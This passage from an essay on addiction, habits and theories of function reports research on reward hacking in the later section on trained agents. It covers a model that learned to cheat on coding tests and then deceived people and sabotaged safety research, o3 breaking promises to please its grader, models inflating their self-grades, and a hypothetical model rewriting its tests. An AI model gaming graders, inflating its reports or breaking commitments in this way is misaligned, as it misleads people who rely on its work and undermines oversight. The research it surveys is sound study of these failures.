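Like other supporters of the organizational theory, Barandiaran and Rama connect goals to self-maintenance, but they apply the idea to behaviour as well as to the body. A person's habits support one another. For example, a teacher gets up early to catch the bus to work, and her salary pays for the flat where she sleeps. Her particular goals belong to this web of habits, which needs different conditions to continue than her body does. She could lose much of it by retiring or emigrating, even if she stayed in perfect health.

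The simplest element of the web is a single habit. It also maintains itself, because each performance strengthens what produces the next. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare a habit to a path across a field, where walkers wear down the grass and the worn grass attracts more walkers.

They simulated the process with a robot that has light sensors and motors. As the robot moves, it records what its sensors and motors are doing and how they are changing. When it comes close to a recorded state again, the record makes the motors change as they did before and draws the robot back towards familiar states. Each record has a weight, w, which changes at the rate

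dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where d is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state and drops quickly towards 0 as it moves away. A record therefore keeps its weight if the robot spends a tenth of its time there. If the robot stays away for 1,000 units of time, the record loses about 85% of its influence.

In the first experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran made a robot move back and forth on one side of a light for 20 units of time, then let its records control it. It continued in much the same way, and when they moved it, it soon returned to the pattern. In the second, they trained robots to approach or avoid a light, and the behaviour continued after unvisited records would have faded. In the third, they gave an untrained robot 5,000 random records and started it from many random positions. It settled into five types of movement, such as circling the light in a square with rounded corners.

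Nothing in the program rewards the robot. Its habits last because performing them preserves the records that produce them, whether or not they benefit the robot. Egbert and Barandiaran note that habits can help or harm their "host" and can also prevent other habits from forming. For example, a robot that always avoids the light never learns what it could do near it.

The model's rule strengthens whatever the robot repeats, so the model shows that such habits are possible, but not that people have them. A 2010 experiment by Jed Rose and colleagues offers some suggestive evidence from smokers, who could choose between puffs on cigarettes with almost no nicotine and injections of nicotine into a vein. They preferred the puffs, so something besides the drug evidently helps sustain the habit. But the taste and feel of smoke may have become rewarding after years of being paired with nicotine, so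 this is not a clear case of a habit without reward.

Barandiaran and Rama think that a lone habit has a kind of goal, which is to repeat itself, but that the habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". They use a mistake that babies make to show how a habit can conflict with another goal. An experimenter hides a toy in the same place several times, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it somewhere else while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby often reaches for the old place out of habit, even though it wants the toy. The more often it has found the toy there, the more reliably it makes this mistake.

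Heroin-seeking is too flexible to be a single habit of this kind, as the search for a new dealer shows. If it is a parasite, it has taken over much of the person.

### Which self does heroin threaten?

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019) argue in *The Enactive Approach to Habits* that a habit has to be judged by its effect on the person's other habits. If maintaining itself were enough to make a habit good, it seems that no lasting habit could be bad. They define a bad habit as one that maintains itself but harms the person's well-being, because it consistently overrules other actions and habits that the situation calls for.

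Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese imagine Alice, a professional cellist who also climbs mountains. Her climbing would be a bad habit if she regularly climbed when she ought to be doing something else, but not merely because an injury might stop her rehearsing. Video games are likewise harmless until they displace homework and friends. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese mention an extreme case in which a player died of exhaustion after two days of continuous play.

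On one account, addiction is one of a person's identities taking control of the rest. For example, a nightclub where someone used to dance and meet people becomes a place to buy drugs. This helps explain why people who intend to stop sometimes smuggle drugs into treatment. Treatment threatens the way of life they now have, and they defend that way of life, often ingeniously.

Heroin can therefore threaten two things, the man's body and his way of life. They often suffer together, but a user with a safe, legal supply might stay fairly healthy while losing his friends and interests. Conversely, a wine lover's drinking might go with good food and a circle of fellow enthusiasts, even though it may be ruining her liver. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese admit they do not yet know how to classify her habit.

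The definition has a more serious problem when a habit takes over someone's whole life. Early in a man's addiction, when he had a job and a family, his heroin habit overrode his other habits. Ten years later he has lost both, and most of the people he knows use heroin, so he has fewer habits left to override. Judged by his present web of habits, heroin might now hold his life together, and treatment might be the threat. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese can reply that his life has narrowed to fewer possibilities for action, but a monk's life is also narrow, and that isn't always bad. They need a reason to prefer a wide web of habits to a narrow one, and self-maintenance alone doesn't provide it.

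The man's own attitude is a better guide. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt argued that when the addict takes the drug, he acts against his own will, because he has sided with the other desire. The man who has tried several times to stop is in this position. Heroin is one of his goals, because he pursues it with skill and foresight, but he does not endorse that goal. So the second of the three claims is the best one to give up. Learning can give a person goals that serve neither survival nor reproduction, and he may still reject them.

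His surroundings may help sustain such a goal. Glackin, Roberts and Krueger, in *Out of our Heads*, argue that surroundings are partly what addiction consists of, not merely a cause of it. Egbert and Barandiaran similarly hold that a habit extends into the environment and disappears if nothing allows a person to perform it. The recovery of most of the addicted soldiers who came home from Vietnam fits this view well. Relapse does not, nor does an experiment that Jeffrey Grimm and colleagues reported in 2001. They kept rats away from cocaine for varying periods and then measured how persistently the rats tried to get it. The rats tried harder after two months than after a few days, so whatever was driving them had grown stronger without any practice.

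### Verdicts on six cases

The theories often disagree about whether a behaviour has a function. The organizational theory appears twice in the table because it can be applied to either the body or the web of habits.

| Behaviour | Selected effects | Learned function | Organizational: body | Organizational: habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosling follows a fox | No | Probably not | No | Yes, while it lasts |
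| Man injects heroin for ten years | No | Yes | No | No, if it displaces the rest |
| Dependent drinker takes a drink | No | Yes | Today only, if he has no treatment | No, if it displaces the rest |
| Person eats a lot of sugar | Yes | Yes | Up to a point | Usually |
| Gambler plays a slot machine | No | Yes | No | No, if it displaces the rest |
| Person drinks coffee every day | Probably not | Yes | A minor one at most | Yes |

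The learned-function column is nearly all "yes" because reward can strengthen harmless and ruinous behaviours in the same way. The criterion is useful for finding out what a behaviour is for, but not for distinguishing coffee from heroin. The gosling is probably the exception, since it attaches itself to the fox without first being rewarded for following it.

The gosling gains nothing by following a fox, and no ancestral gosling did either, so this behaviour has no function according to two of the theories. But a young gosling arranges its feeding and resting around the animal it follows, so for as long as it survives, its other habits depend on following the fox.

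The selected-effects theory and the organizational theory of the body both imply that heroin is not an addicted person's goal, but for different reasons. The selected-effects theory relies on what natural selection favored in the person's ancestors, while the organizational theory relies on the harm heroin does to the person's own health. A clean and steady supply would weaken the health reason without affecting the one about ancestry.

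When a dependent drinker has a drink, relief from withdrawal rewards him, so his drinking has a learned function even when it does his body nothing but harm. If he keeps his job and sees his friends at the pub, drinking might also support his other habits for years before it begins to displace them.

Sugar is the only item with a clear "yes" under selected effects, because even a sixth doughnut supplies the energy that the taste for sugar evolved to get. The answer is more qualified under the organizational theory of the body, because the body may not need that energy. Eating cake at birthdays also supports other habits, such as seeing relatives, while secret binges tend to displace those habits.

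Our ancestors had no slot machines, so only learning could have given the gambler's playing a function, and he may have learned to play for something other than money. If the lights and music have been rewarding him, his playing can fully perform its learned function even as he loses everything he owns. For someone who plays once a week with friends and stops at ten dollars, playing may help maintain the friendships.

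Under the selected-effects account, drinking coffee would count as a person's own goal only if Hagen and his colleagues are right that humans evolved to take small doses of plant poisons. Coffee often gives people a reason to sit down together and rarely stops them doing anything else, whatever its effects on the body.

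## Reward hacking and wireheading in trained agents

Computer scientists devised the reward prediction error to train programs before neuroscientists found it in the brain. Programs that learn from reward also learn behaviour that earns reward but benefits nobody. These programs are useful for testing the theories of function because their engineers know exactly what they rewarded, whereas nobody has such a record for a heroin user's brain.

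### When a measure and a goal come apart

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats and accepted a tail as proof. People began cutting off rats' tails and releasing the rats to breed. The tail was a proxy, a measurable signal that people pursue in place of what it normally indicates.

Yohan John and colleagues argued in 2024 that the same process, which they call proxy failure, occurs in brains, markets and institutions. Proxy failure requires a goal, a proxy that tracks the goal imperfectly, and competitors that gain by scoring well on the proxy. The competitors find ways to raise their scores, some of which don't advance the goal, and the proxy becomes a worse guide to the goal. In a school, the competitors may be teachers whose pay depends on test results. In the brain, roughly, they are possible courses of action, and the proxy is a dopamine signal that normally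 indicates something worth having.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define exactly when a program's reward is open to this problem. A policy, π, is a rule for what to do in each situation. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy brings on average, measured either by the proxy or by what the designers really care about. The proxy is hackable if the program could follow two policies, π and π′, such that

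J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Suppose someone wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each room equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these results at 1 and 2. This proxy reward is hackable because a worse plan can score higher than a better one. That can't happen if the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, so that proxy is not hackable.

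That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans both the attic and the kitchen nine times in ten, and otherwise does nothing. On average this earns 0.9 and is worth 1.8 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1, so the worse plan now scores higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

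Almost any proxy is hackable, but pursuing one isn't always harmful. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, x and y, whose true value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Someone who starts with 3 of each and pursues only x can first use up the spare resources, which raises x to about 3.6 and the total from 6 to 6.6. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and they end up with about 4.25 of x and none of y, which is worse than where they started. But someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4, would end up slightly better off.

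Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on which policies are possible. When the only sweet things were fruit and honey, seeking sweetness was a fairly good way to get energy. Artificial sweeteners made it possible to get a lot of sweetness with almost no energy. In some cases of evolutionary mismatch, as in this one, a proxy worked well until new options appeared.

### Sweeteners, drugs and beetles

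The errors of animals and people that earlier sections described have counterparts in trained programs:

| Animal or person | Trained program | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eats artificial sweetener | A boat in a racing game circles to collect bonus points instead of racing | The signal is misleading about what it normally indicates |
| Someone injects heroin | A program changes its own score | The behaviour acts on the signal directly |
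| A male beetle mounts a bottle | A program trained to reach a coin runs past it | A response that worked in one setting goes wrong in another |

Wireheading, named after experiments with electrodes in the brain, means acting directly on the reward signal or its inputs. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. Rats given such a lever may neglect food and sleep to keep pressing it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out that a program could tamper with the rule that computes its reward, or with the information that the rule uses. They class both the electrodes and pleasurable drugs as tampering with the rule or its output. Heroin changes the output by producing a reward signal when nothing good has happened. If regular use raises a set-point in the body, as need-based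 theories of reward propose, it changes the rule as well.

Skalse and colleagues consider the line between gaming a reward and tampering with it somewhat imprecise. Someone who puts sweetener in coffee, for example, is gaming a reward but also giving the tongue false information.

Unlike the boat, which collects points, the program that runs past the coin earns nothing by its error. In its training levels, the coin always lay at the far right. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to run right, but nobody could distinguish this from learning to reach the coin until the coin was moved. Selection acted on male beetles under much the same conditions, because every large, brown, shiny object they met was a female.

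Heroin use belongs in two rows of the table. Each dose sends a reward signal to the brain's learning system, so in terms of learning, heroin use is wireheading. In terms of evolution, a heroin user is like the program that runs past the coin, because injecting heroin doesn't increase the number of descendants a person has.

### Programs that can pay themselves

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to produce addiction in a program that played the video game Snake. The snake grows by one square whenever it eats a seed, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave 1.5 or 6 times the reward of a seed but made the snake grow by four or eight squares. Programs that trained with the drug scored worse than programs for which the drug did nothing. Their snakes also ate slightly more drugs than seeds,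 but the difference was not significant.

This is weak evidence of addiction, because a snake that grows quickly is harder to steer, which alone could explain the low scores. Behzadan and colleagues also calculated that the drug's reward would have to reach 60 to guarantee addictive behaviour, but their strongest drug gave only about 5.6. They built on Redish's model of addiction, in which a drug produces an error that learning can never cancel, but their drug only gave a larger reward.

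Africa and Ting (2026) found clearer results in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, where two small language models graded their own work. In one condition, a model's reward was the grade it gave itself. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward depended on an outside measure of quality. When one of the models, Llama, wrote summaries and its own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the real quality score was about 0.05. With outside grading and no self-assessment, the quality score was about 0.20.

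Part of the inflation was overconfidence. On summaries, the grades the models gave themselves exceeded the real scores by about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. Cheating also doesn't always replace doing the task, since the other model, Mistral, inflated its grades for arithmetic while getting 75% of the answers right.

A program that can always give itself full marks gets more reward by doing so than by working honestly, so training unsurprisingly produces inflated grades. The result is less obvious when working honestly gets more reward.

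### A button that resets every need

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with an agent, a program that moves around a small grid of rooms. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, minus a deduction for the time taken.

Metoyer also gave the agent three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up an object, and opening or closing a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, rises a little at every step, and falls when the agent takes the relevant action. The agent's total drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in D, or a penalty equal to the rise.

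However long an episode lasts, these rewards can't add up to more than 0.75. If D₀ is the drive at the start and Dₙ the drive after n steps, the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum), leaving D₀ − Dₙ. Dₙ can't be less than 0, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. This limit also holds if later rewards are weighted less than earlier ones.

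One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made it a button that reset all three needs to 0. Pressing it at the start gives the full reward of 0.75, but later presses only return the reward the agent has lost since the last press. If the needs rise by 1/160 per step after a press and the agent does nothing else to relieve them, then after 16 steps each need is 0.1 and D is 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 in reward, which another press returns.

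The best plan is to press once or twice and still go to the goal. For each of 200 random layouts, Metoyer found a plan of this kind that earned at least 1.46, nearly twice the most an agent could earn without reaching the goal. A capped reward like this therefore gives an agent no reason to abandon its task.

Agents with the button nevertheless solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 matched runs without it. In a second task, fetching a ball from behind a locked door, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

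Most of the agents failed to learn the task; they had not become obsessed with the button. An agent acting at random would press it on about 14% of steps. These agents pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, and their overall behaviour stayed close to random. In all but one of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal by chance at some point, usually early in training, but very few agents learned to go back to it.

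Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that almost random behaviour already earned nearly all the available relief. The small, frequent rewards from the button may then have masked the rare reward for reaching the goal. The agents did keep their needs low, and in replays on the same layouts they collected 93–96% of the capped reward.

With one group of settings, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the goal reward alone. All 20 learned it when the needs were added without the button, but only 1 did when both were added. The needs greatly helped agents that had to do something useful to relieve them.

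Metoyer then charged these agents for each press:

| Price per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Before running the test, Metoyer predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1. The penalty differs from the prizes that helped some stimulant users to abstain, because the agents faced it from the beginning of training. The experiment therefore shows how to prevent the failure, not how to cure it in someone like a heroin user, who already pays a high price and continues.

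Another of Metoyer's results looks more like addiction. Some agents without a button learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly for the whole episode. This relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, and the agents lost more reward than they gained. When the needs rose quickly, at 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did this. Starting agents near the goal early in training, so that they would discover it sooner, did not reduce the behaviour. But the behaviour disappeared when Metoyer turned off a step in the learning algorithm that rescales each batch of results, and it did not last in the second task. It therefore seems to depend on details of the algorithm and may reveal little about brains.

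### Language models and their graders

Companies train language models partly by giving them tasks and rewarding answers that a grader scores highly. The grader may be another model or a set of automated tests. A model can learn to do the task, but it can also learn to exploit the grader.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking with programming tasks from the company's real training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, and it learned to cheat on the tasks, for instance by making a program report success before the tests had run. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as deceiving people and sabotaging AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways.

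A model that does well on its tasks might be trying to help or trying to please its grader, and the two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards helpful answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these motives by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of its training, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

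Each copy then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. In a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In an earlier version the rates were 40% and 24%, so the model seems to have become more sensitive to its grader as training continued. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, extra training in cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

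This is good evidence because the researchers changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. However, the invented documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version. Models can also recognize such experiments as tests. In one example, a model sided with users because it predicted a grader would reward this.

The effect may also not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. It probably had much less of this training than o3, so both results may be right.

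Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common. Task variety may be one such pressure, since the toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that a model trained on more kinds of task is more likely to start seeking reward.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of using a successful strategy by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, the odds of using a trick that works only there have risen about 21,000-fold (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). If the same 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick gets only 10 rounds and its odds rise by about 10%. All 1,000 rounds still raise the odds of a habit of working out what the grader rewards, so this habit can overtake the tricks even if it was extremely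 rare at first.

### Do trained systems seek reward?

Many researchers doubt that trained systems seek reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. If engineers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, it may acquire a routine that grabs any rubbish in front of its camera, and that routine need not represent reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models this way, as collections of patterns that gain or lose influence through training.

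People often fit Turner's description. Someone who has never used heroin may know that it would be intensely rewarding and still not want to try it. Heroin users want heroin, but probably few of them want a dopamine signal as such.

Butlin's theory seems to imply the opposite, that any system trained by reward has reward as its goal. But he uses "goal" in a sense that doesn't require the robot to represent reward internally, so he and Turner could agree about how the robot works.

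The experiment with o3 tests the narrower question of whether the model would change its behaviour when it learned what its grader preferred. It did, whereas a fixed routine for writing code would not have changed. Training by reward can therefore produce a reward-seeker, although Turner's argument shows that it need not. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, which may differ between ordinary conversation and tasks that resemble training. They also don't claim that the model values a high grade for its own sake. The model might be trying to please the grader to protect some other aim, as a student might want good marks only to get a job.

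### Is a hack a malfunction?

Suppose that a language model has learned to rewrite the tests that are supposed to check its code. A supporter of the selected-effects theory who accepts that selection can happen within a single system could argue as follows:

1. The function of a part or a behaviour is the effect for which selection kept it.
2. Training is a kind of selection.
3. Training kept this behaviour because rewriting the tests raised the model's score.

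The behaviour's function is therefore to raise the score by rewriting the tests. A model that does this fails to do what its designers intended, but nothing in it is malfunctioning.

Butlin supports the second premise by arguing that training preserves combinations of connections with the right effects and modifies the others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence from language models. Its developers used a method from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour would become, based on how common it was before training by reward and how much the reward favoured it. Their method predicts that average reward rises quickly when attempts at a task get very different scores, and stops rising when they all score the same. The predicted gains correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 training runs.

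The comparison with selection is weaker for individual connections than for behaviours. Training normally adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that should raise the score and seldom removes any, so a connection may have no rivals to outlast, unlike the connections in the kittens' brains. Behaviours do compete, because the probabilities of a model's possible answers must add up to 1, and one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. There is therefore a better case for saying that the cheating has a function than for saying that the connections behind it do, as there was with the heroin user's routine of finding and injecting the drug.

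The third premise is easy to accept for a behaviour that has only ever worked by cheating, but harder to accept for a general skill at passing tests. If that skill usually worked by producing correct code, its function could be described as passing the tests or as writing correct code. Which description we choose determines whether the skill is performing its function when it finds a way to pass with faulty code. The same problem arose for evolved functions in the case of the gosling that follows a fox.

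*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, defends the alternative view that a program's functions come from people's purposes. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, whatever its developers trained it to do. Its parts have the function of contributing to this purpose, even if nobody knows how they work. For example, the Romans did not know which minerals made their concrete last in seawater, but on this view those minerals still had a function.

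On this account, a model that people use to write working code fails at its function when it rewrites the tests. It is harder to say what is wrong with the part that does the rewriting, because that part contributes nothing to working code. It therefore seems to have no function, and a part with no function can't malfunction. As with bound feet, a human purpose and a history of selection can set different standards for the same thing. The history is needed to explain why a model cheats, though people who want to repair it will usually care about the purpose.

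Butlin holds that a system keeps its goals after training ends, because its actions still come from what it learned. By the same reasoning, a hack could keep its function in a released model that no longer receives any reward. Butlin denies that a program trained only to copy a reward-trained agent's behaviour has the agent's goals, even though it might act identically, because its own training took no account of the consequences of each action.

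The organizational theory does not apply to such a model by itself. A language model doesn't take in energy and use it to rebuild the computers it runs on. Technicians maintain those computers, and the model would remain stored on a disk if nobody used it for a year. Because the model does not have to keep itself going, none of its behaviour can have the function of doing so, and none can count as a failure under the theory.

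Having needs makes Metoyer's agents only superficially more like living things. If a need stays at its maximum for the whole episode, the agent loses reward but otherwise continues exactly as before, whereas hunger matters to an animal because it will die if it never eats.

One could instead apply the organizational theory to the company that runs the model. The company made the model, customers pay to use it, and the company spends some of that money on keeping the model running. If a company counts as a self-maintaining system, which is debatable, then writing good code could have a function in it. Cheating might also have a function for as long as it impressed customers, but would lose it if they found out and left.

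### How reward hacking differs from addiction

When a model learns to rewrite its tests, training has directly rewarded the cheating through the same process that built the model's useful skills. Heroin-seeking is favoured only by the user's learning, since evolution never rewarded heroin use, so the closest parallel to a hack is a learned habit. Comparing training with evolution to conclude that addiction has an evolved function therefore confuses evolution with learning.

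Reward hacking also differs from addiction in who is harmed. Heroin damages the person who injects it, but when a model cheats on its tests, the person who relied on the code suffers. The model loses nothing unless its developers retrain it, and it is doubtful that even retraining harms it. In some ways the model is more like a cheating contractor than an addict. Wakefield's account of disorder requires harm to the person as well as a failed function, and a model that hacks its reward may meet neither requirement.

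No one has shown that these systems have anything like an addict's conflict. The man who has injected heroin for ten years wants to stop and has tried several times. Metoyer's agents did not struggle against the button, and most never learned another way to behave. A language model may produce text about a conflict between its instructions and its grader, as o3 sometimes did, but that alone doesn't show that it wants to stop.

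Finally, developers can change what they reward and train the system again, as Metoyer did by penalizing button presses. Doctors cannot directly change how a brain assigns reward. They can block heroin's effect with a drug such as naltrexone, which occupies the same receptors, but patients have to keep taking it, and many stop.
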